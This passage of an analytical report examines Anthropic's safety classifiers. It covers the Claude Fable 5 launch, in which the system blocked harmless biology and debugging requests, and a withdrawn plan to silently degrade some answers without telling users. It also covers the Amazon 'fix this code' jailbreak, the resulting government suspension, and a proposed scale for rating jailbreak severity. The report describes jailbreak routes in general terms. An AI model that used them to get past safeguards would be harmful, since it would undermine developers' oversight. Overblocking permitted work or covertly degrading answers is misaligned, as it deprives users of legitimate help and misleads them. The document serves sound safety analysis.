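| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
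| Cascade with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no universal jailbreak. The vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Anthropic estimates that the extra computing adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

### How much came from blocking more

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation. The baseline for that drop is the 0.38 points of January 2025, which Anthropic measured in a small sample with a different model and narrower rules. A closer comparison in the table shows refusals falling by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. These figures also come from different models and periods, and they count every refused query, including any that should have been refused.

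Almost all of the security gain in the table seems to come from better discrimination. Replacing separate classifiers with an exchange classifier reduced both vulnerabilities and refusals. The effect of the last step, adding the probe, is less clear. Vulnerabilities per million attempts fell from 9 to 5, but refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050%, so the final system may be more secure partly because it blocks more. It may also be no more secure than the previous system. At that system's rate, testers would have found between one and two vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they found one. The probe certainly reduced the system's compute use by a factor of eight.

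Pooling the three newer systems gives a more reliable comparison. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old design's rate. The later testers also had some advantages, such as higher rewards for universal jailbreaks and practice questions with the grading criteria. These should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, so the real improvement may be larger than the difference in counts.

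Discrimination may well keep improving. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 open models, including probes of the design that Cunningham and colleagues used. They measured a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a random harmful example below a random harmless one, and found that with plenty of training data the error follows

E(N) = A × N^(−α),

where N is the size of the guarded model and A and α are constants that depend on the task and the family of models. On a test of telling true statements from false ones, the error fell from 0.18 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion. Each doubling in size cut the error by between 7% and 24%, depending on the family. Larger models also needed far fewer labelled examples. If this holds for frontier models, developers will get better probes as their models grow, without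 blocking any more harmless requests. The measure averages over all possible thresholds, though, and a commercial classifier has to work at one where false positives are extremely rare.

### Stronger attacks and narrow coverage

Some attackers are more capable than the bounty participants. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that a fully automated method had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier successful attack of this kind. The method took months to develop and about 660,000 queries to run, while the classifiers are mainly meant to stop less skilled people with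 smaller budgets. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone can stop such attacks and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests.

Anthropic had also been partly reassured that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that two techniques lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA's hardest questions from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other, but they warned that attackers could probably find techniques that lower performance less. The strongest attack in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) got past Anthropic's deployed biology classifier at least 92% of the time and reduced the models' capability by less than 5%.

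A classifier can protect only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that for 11 months the classifiers did not cover exchanges with the company's contractors. This gap has no bearing on how accurately the classifiers distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but a product's security depends on both coverage and accuracy.

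The tests also cover a small set of dangers. Anthropic designed the safeguards for attackers who need dozens of detailed answers over weeks or months, and it acknowledges in its safeguards report that protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes the blocked content as a narrow category related to CBRN weapons. Few users ask about anything close to it, which helps keep the overall refusal rate low. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 3.4% of harmless conversations on the topic it guards and none on any other. If that topic makes up 1% of traffic, the classifier blocks 0.034% of all conversations. If the topic makes up 30%, as programming might on some services, an equally accurate classifier blocks about 1%.

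## The launch of Claude Fable 5 with deliberately broad blocking

The constitutional classifiers of 2025 covered a subject that few users asked about. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that covered hacking in general and most of biology and chemistry, so they affected many more users.

### One model in two forms

In April Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model only to selected defenders of important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. Two months later it released the new model in two forms. Fable 5 had cyber safeguards and was available to anyone, at twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models. Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, the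 version without those safeguards.

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively "to release the model both safely and quickly", and conceded that they were "stricter than would be ideal". The company explained in its *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the release, that it had put robustness and coverage first and would work on precision afterwards, so the wide safety margin was a stopgap until it had a better classifier. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*) that the margin might send some legitimate scientific and security work to the weaker model.

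The cyber safeguards use the two-stage design from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with a probe as the first stage. Anthropic trained them on harmful exchanges and on attacks that its automated red-teamers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses software tools over many steps, because such tasks make large-scale abuse possible.

The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to write attack code in a test where nobody tried to evade them, but only after 27 turns on average. 10a Labs, one of the outside testers, found that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together. That helps against attackers who avoid suspicious words, but the first pieces may get through.

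### What a fallback took away

Anthropic's apps fell back to Opus 4.8 automatically. The API, which other companies' software uses to access the model, returned a refusal with a reason by default, and developers had to turn on fallback themselves. The same classifier decision could therefore give a chat user a slightly worse answer or stop a company's program halfway through a job.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 weakened answers more on some tasks than on others. In Anthropic's test of turning known Firefox flaws into working attacks, the new model without safeguards succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. On reproducing a known flaw from a description, they scored 83.8% and 78.1%. The fallback therefore denied attackers most of the new model's advantage in writing attack code, while defenders who only wanted to reproduce a flaw lost little.

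Outside cybersecurity, the best figures on performance lost to the safeguards come from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. When the safeguards diverted tasks to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%, close to the 15.8% that Opus 4.8 scored on the test on its own. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap between 22.8% and 17.6% is only a rough measure of the loss.

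### What "less than 5% of sessions" counts

Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it is not a false positive rate. But attackers surely account for far less than 5% of sessions, so most of the affected sessions probably belonged to people who meant no harm. Many of these people were asking about subjects that Anthropic had chosen to block.

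The figure also counts sessions rather than requests, so a session with one fallback in 50 requests counts the same as a session with 50 fallbacks. This makes the figure hard to compare with the 0.05% of queries that the classifiers refused in Anthropic's earlier tests. If, hypothetically, a typical session had 20 requests and an affected one had a single fallback, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of requests, still five times the earlier rate. The figure also leaves out work that users never brought to Fable 5 because they expected a block, and it does not show whether the blocked request was incidental or central to the session.

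An average also doesn't show which users are blocked most often. If three sessions in 100 concerned biology and 90% of them triggered a fallback, while 2% of all other sessions did, the average would be 4.6%. That fits Anthropic's description, but a biologist could hardly use the model for work.

Independent testers found a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. The rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. These tests contain far more difficult science than ordinary traffic does, so they are of little use for judging the typical user's experience, but they probably reflect a scientist's experience better than the 5% figure does.

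Vals AI also scored Fable 5 twice, once counting the answers from Opus 4.8 and once counting every refusal as a failure. The second method lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA's hardest science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model's rank from second to 94th.

Anthropic's own test of over-refusal could not reveal the problem. Fable 5 declined 0.01% of harmless but sensitive prompts when Anthropic tested it without the instructions its chat app adds, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8. But Anthropic ran the test with model switching on, so an answer from Opus 4.8 presumably did not count as a refusal. The prompts also covered Anthropic's general usage rules, such as those on violence and child safety, rather than focusing on the subjects the new classifiers guarded.

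### Tests of the cyber safeguards

Anthropic and several outside groups attacked the cyber safeguards before the launch. Some of them ran their attacks on Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards.

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, no universal one |
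| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | Single requests, with and without 30 public techniques | No harmful request answered |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Jailbreak for single requests, partial success on long tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | One hard task and several simpler ones completed, no universal jailbreak |
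| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |

The 1,000 hours of bounty testing are the best-known evidence, but participants did not test Fable 5 itself. They also had to work inside a fixed program, where they could not run large automated attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic acknowledges that all of this limits its confidence. Both successful jailbreaks were on simpler tasks with plausible legitimate uses.

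Anthropic's automated attacker could retry, which makes its result more informative. It completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. Lack of ability can't explain the drop, since Anthropic had chosen tasks that weaker models could usually do. The security improvement is very large, but Anthropic had changed the classifiers' training and coverage as well as how cautiously they blocked. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement required blocking more harmless requests.

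The UK institute's result makes the perfect score against 30 public techniques less impressive. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws, the same general kind of request the unnamed partner had tested. Developers can train against techniques that are already public, but the institute adapted its own. Nasr and colleagues had found the same gap between fixed and adapted attacks on academic defences.

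After about two more days, the institute's testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. The institute cautioned that these interim results did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models. Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and that it would move quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. That expectation had roughly held so far on long tasks, which Anthropic considers the greater danger, although the safeguards had lasted an afternoon on single requests.

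Tests after the launch also found that old techniques had become much less useful. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* counts 130 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. 0DIN's testing of Fable 5 ended early, so 11 is a minimum. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests of many kinds. Both models resisted most attempts. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that changed after each failure.

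### The jailbreak claimed by Pliny the Liberator

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents to obtain useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published screenshots and the model's alleged system prompt.

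Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said a real jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or a sophisticated cyberattack. According to the company, Pliny had only got the model to continue after it had declined, a weakness of nearly all language models, and had not defeated the separate classifiers. Anthropic also disputed the origin and value of the outputs. It reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content past the safeguards.

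The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse can be a jailbreak in the usual sense, even if no one bypasses the classifiers. Some of what Pliny claimed to have obtained, such as advice on psychological manipulation, was outside the subjects the new classifiers cover, so obtaining it would not be evidence of whether they work. If the rest was general information from public sources, as Anthropic says, this was a minor jailbreak at most. Anthropic later acknowledged that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

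Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claim about where the outputs came from, because only the company has the logs. Its review of usage is also weak evidence, since a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may well get past a later search too. Still, screenshots of general information do not show that Pliny got anything dangerous, and it was up to Pliny to prove the jailbreak claim.

The security expert Bruce Schneier nevertheless sided with the critics. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". The UK institute's results, which Anthropic had published on launch day, support that statement better than Pliny's screenshots do, at least for single requests.

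### Complaints and the case for early access

Users soon found that Fable 5 blocked some plainly harmless questions. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee reported that asking "What is protein?" switched him to Opus 4.8, though Fable 5 answered the question normally by the time he published. Lee thought the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

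The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reported the same problem, and its headline suggests that even a greeting could trigger a block. According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic told The Register that it was working to reduce false positives in biology. Security professionals also complained. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

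The best defence of the launch came from *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong. The review argued that Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos 5, so people were comparing Fable 5 with a product they could not have had. The realistic alternative to falling back to Opus 4.8 in 5% of cases was using Opus 4.8 all the time.

This argument changes the break-even calculation. The harm from a mistaken block, H, depends on what the user would have had without the release. If the alternative was Opus 4.8, a fallback in the chat app did almost no harm beyond the interruption. But the same comparison makes missed attacks count for more. If Anthropic had kept the model from the public, nobody in the public could have jailbroken it. Every attack that the classifiers missed therefore counts against the release, including those that any classifier would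 have missed. Early access was worthwhile only if the benefit to everyone else exceeded the harm from missed attacks.

Most users benefited from the launch, but people whose whole field the classifiers covered gained very little. The argument for launching with broad blocking also relies on Anthropic's judgement that it could not have had a more precise classifier ready in June, and the company had its own reasons to hurry. Goldman (2026) points out in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed paperwork for a stock market listing. The argument is strongest for the first weeks, because once Anthropic could build a more precise classifier, the alternative to broad blocking became Fable 5 with fewer mistaken blocks rather than Opus 4.8 for everyone.

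### Hidden safeguards and the cost of making them visible

Anthropic's limits on requests about building frontier language models, including the design of large training systems, caused more anger than all the mistaken blocks. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other companies' development of powerful AI, which might come without comparable protections. According to the original system card, it would make Fable 5's answers to these requests worse, for instance by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations. It would do this without telling the user, instead of falling back to another model.

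Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The estimate reassured few people, because users could not know whether they were affected. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the model in his own field. He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for biology and hacking, and suspected that the company was protecting its commercial lead. Other critics feared that academic researchers would not be able to measure the model properly.

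Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic backed down, and requests of this kind would now fall back openly to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers against new threats.

The LessWrong review explains why a developer that tells users when a request triggers the classifier may have to block a wider margin of requests. The notice shows attackers immediately that a request was caught, so they can keep rewording it until the notice no longer appears. If the system silently weakens an answer instead, they have to work out whether a safeguard or a model error caused the bad answer, which is slow and uncertain. The review still prefers a visible downgrade in 0.3% of cases to a hidden one in 0.03%, because hidden limits make far more people doubt the answers they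 get.

That is a reasonable tradeoff for honest answers, though the tenfold difference is the reviewer's illustration, not a measurement. The same reasoning applies to hacking and biology, where Anthropic had shown notices from the start. It may have blocked some harmless requests there because it told users when the safeguards were triggered.

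## The Amazon report, the suspension of Fable 5 and the repair that followed

Anthropic expected people to jailbreak Fable 5, and it had widened the safety margin partly so that most jailbreaks would give access to nothing dangerous. Three days after the launch, the US government restricted the model over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor in this sense. Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks, and it blocked more routine programming work after its return than before.

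### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had researchers testing Fable 5's safeguards in the week of the launch. The most detailed public description of their report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and set up the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

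Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* explains that the researchers used open-source programs with publicly listed flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems. When the researchers asked it to fix the code instead, it complied, and after some manual work they had scripts that tested the fixes.

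A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a request for repairs also reveals where the flaws are. Anthropic later confirmed that the technique had led Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Testing a repair is hard to distinguish from demonstrating an attack, because the obvious test is to try the attack and see whether it still works.

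Moussouris rejected the claim that this was a bypass. She called it "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security", because defenders find, fix and test flaws this way every day.

### The order of 12 June

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

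Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call giving the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an unspecified "national security threat".

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The letter, from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

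Lawyers questioned whether export law extends this far. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that it is unclear whether a provider has exported anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

### The government's reasons

*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, reports that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Lutnick did cite laws that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

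David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave a fuller explanation on X the next day. He said a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls "reluctantly" when Amodei declined. Sacks thought a bypass that gave access to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

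Other officials objected mainly to how Anthropic had responded. One blamed its "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to the company replied that it had never refused to fix anything and had received no details to act on. Both sides may be describing the same calls. Anthropic did not have a new classifier ready until the end of June, so if the deadline was 90 minutes, it could only comply by withdrawing the models.

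The jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for the suspension. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, amid a dispute over which foreign organisations Anthropic had given access to Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

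According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the rules did not require them to. If Kessler is right, the suspension is poor evidence of how dangerous the jailbreak was, because the government was mainly worried about the model itself.

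### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's main defence was that the Amazon technique gave attackers no new capabilities. It tried the same tasks on other models and found that many less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

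Many security professionals agreed. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 had signed an open letter by 15 June asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it. The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and writing attacks, but said they were "not uniquely good at these tasks". They argued that withdrawing the best models would hurt defenders while Chinese models were quickly improving.

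The comparison shows that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers no uplift, but not that the technique could never provide any. The researchers had used flaws that were already public or that they had planted. Weaker models could find those too, so the test could not show what the strongest model is capable of. A test that could would apply the technique to code with flaws that only the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can find, then check whether Fable 5 pointed them out. Anthropic said that the technique had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos, but it did not describe a test of this kind.

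So Sacks's fear was not absurd, though nobody published evidence for it. Fox Business reported that the workaround had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, but neither Moussouris's description nor Anthropic's supports that report. A government ought to have better evidence than a possibility before it takes a product away from everybody.

The government's standard also seems impossible to meet. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every company the same way. An official told Axios that the government would not do so, because other companies' models did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic was judging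 the jailbreak by what the researchers had obtained with it, rather than by what the underlying model could do, as the government was.

### The return of Fable 5

Officials relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June they let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 returned first despite having fewer safeguards, but only vetted organisations could use it. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

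He said his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the technology would reach people who should not have it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. According to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

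The most visible change for users was a new safety classifier that Anthropic trained in close cooperation with the government. It blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the model might still provide some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought highly even of the safeguards whose failure had led to the controls, so their verdict is little help in judging how much the new classifier added.

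### What the repair cost

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests, but it did not say in its announcement how many more, or how many users this would affect. It also left out how many attempts the 99% figure was based on and whether the classifier had stopped reworded versions of the technique. Without this information, outsiders cannot calculate how many extra harmless requests the classifier blocks for each extra attack it stops.

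An outside benchmark gives some idea of the cost. Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work, ran Fable 5 before the suspension and again after its return. The results in Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* are the shares of tasks that the model completed at the first attempt:

| Test | June | July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 |
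| Software: debugging from a running system's data | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 |
| Software: average of both | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 |
| Professional services tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

Almost all of the loss was in debugging. Opus 4.8, the model Fable 5 falls back to, scored 45.3% on the software test, so Fable 5's lead over it shrank from about 20 points to 9.5. If diverted tasks succeed as often as Opus 4.8 does on average, a loss of 10.7 points would mean that the new classifier diverted about half of all the software tasks, or nearly every debugging task. The true share may have been smaller, because switching models halfway through a job can do more harm than using the weaker one from the start.

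Mercor did not report how often the model fell back, so something else may have contributed to the drop. But the pattern fits Anthropic's warning, and office work outside software was unaffected. While the model was offline, Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. The first claim was too strong, since Anthropic did block the technique, but the second looks right. Anthropic itself lists debugging and log analysis as benign cybersecurity uses that the classifiers are not intended to block.

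Anthropic said it would refine the classifier to reduce these mistakes. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published in October, still described the safeguards on its general models as blocking "most cyber work".

### What a breach of the margin proves

Anthropic presented the incident as an example of the safety margin working, because the technique had got into the margin but not past it. It considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor in this sense.

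The bell-curve model partly supports this. In the earlier example, the jailbreak that lowered every score by 1 let through another 34% of harmful requests at the threshold of 2, but only another 14% at the threshold of 1, where the margin is wider.

This defence makes the repair hard to justify. If the margin covers only harmless requests, a breach proves very little and blocking the technique again adds very little protection. When the attacker could have got the same answer from Haiku 4.5, a missed attack does almost no harm, and preventing it does not justify blocking even a handful of debugging sessions. The newsletter writer McGuire made a related complaint in *The Fable Debacle*, writing that "Broad and strong are not the same property" in response to Anthropic's boast that users found its safeguards too broad.

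A wide safety margin also creates jailbreaks that would not otherwise exist. Anthropic said that other public models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report without any bypass. Nobody calls such help a jailbreak when a model gives it on request, but Fable 5 had refused, so getting the same help by another route counted as defeating a safeguard. Officials who hear that researchers defeated the safeguards on a very powerful model may not ask whether those safeguards were protecting anything.

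The repair may have protected something after all, partly because the danger of a request to fix code depends on the code. Fixing a flaw that every scanner detects helps nobody attack anything, but fixing an undiscovered flaw in widely used software shows an attacker where it is. The classifier may not be able to tell how hard a flaw is to find, so a technique that works on code with obvious flaws might keep working on code with hidden ones. Testing this before retraining the classifier would have shown whether the repair was worth blocking more harmless requests.

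The other reason is that one output was arguably not in the safety margin. Anthropic classes exploit writing as high-risk dual use, so the classifier failed when it let through the single demonstration of an exploit, even though the result was of no use to an attacker. Anthropic called the reported behaviour a borderline case, which seems fair for the report as a whole but generous for that one output.

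The repair probably had a political benefit too. Sacks had said the government wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. If the alternative was no Fable 5, users were better off with a version that often passed their debugging requests to Opus 4.8. But a developer can only expect that benefit when a government is restricting its product, and the benefit isn't evidence that the blocked requests were dangerous.

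### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Much of the dispute arose because there was no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic therefore began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. They based it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the work includes finding a standard definition of a universal jailbreak.

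In July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale has five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Four axes determine a jailbreak's level.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Output at expert level, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
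| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking and ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. If a model produces many supposed flaws and only an expert can tell which are real, the capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs that expertise.

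The draft adds the scores to get a provisional level. Adding makes sense because Anthropic intends the scale to be roughly logarithmic, with each level several times as serious as the one below. If each extra point on an axis multiplies the risk by some factor, adding points is the same as multiplying the factors. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is harmless, and a simple sum could still give it points for being easy, broad and public. The draft therefore stops scoring if capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

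Assessors may use their judgement to raise the provisional level but not to lower it. They may raise it, for example, when a single output is severe enough to require a response by itself, when no repair is possible in the near term, or when combining the jailbreak with another makes it much worse. Ruling out reductions is a sensible safeguard if the developer is doing the scoring, since a developer will usually prefer a lower level.

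A level can still fall when the facts change. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero. The score falls because it is calculated against what other tools can do at the time, not because anyone has used discretion to lower it.

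If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon technique that led to Fable 5's suspension would also be rated CJS-0, the same class as no jailbreak at all. It would score high for ease of use, since it needed only an ordinary request, and for discoverability once newspapers had described it, but neither score would change the rating.

That result depends heavily on which tools count as widely available and which code they are tested on, and the Amazon report shows how much the choice of code matters. Because the baseline moves, a developer that releases a powerful model with weak safeguards reduces the capability gain, and so the severity, of jailbreaks of everyone else's models. That is correct as a measure of added risk, but it means the least careful developer sets the standard for the others.

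### Criticism and rival proposals

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) welcomed the idea of a severity score for jailbreaks but doubted that CVSS was a good model for it. CVSS measures how severe a flaw could be, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The newsletter cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, and notes that the US government has stopped basing its repair deadlines on these scores.

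The CJS draft has a similar gap, because it leaves out what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same technique is much more dangerous against a model that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot. This objection is strongest for organisations that build products on a model. An average across deployments may be good enough for Anthropic when it decides how urgently to retrain a classifier that protects all its users.

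Resilient Cyber also expressed concern that the companies drafting the scale would be grading their own products, and suggested that an independent body take it over. It favoured AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities from the security organisation OWASP. The newsletter's writer discloses being a founding member of that project.

Self-grading matters because developers also control what happens after a report. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and to start deploying measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as they are confirmed, but Anthropic itself does the confirming. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers usually listen to his non-profit,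 FAR.AI, which tests models for many of them, but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act.

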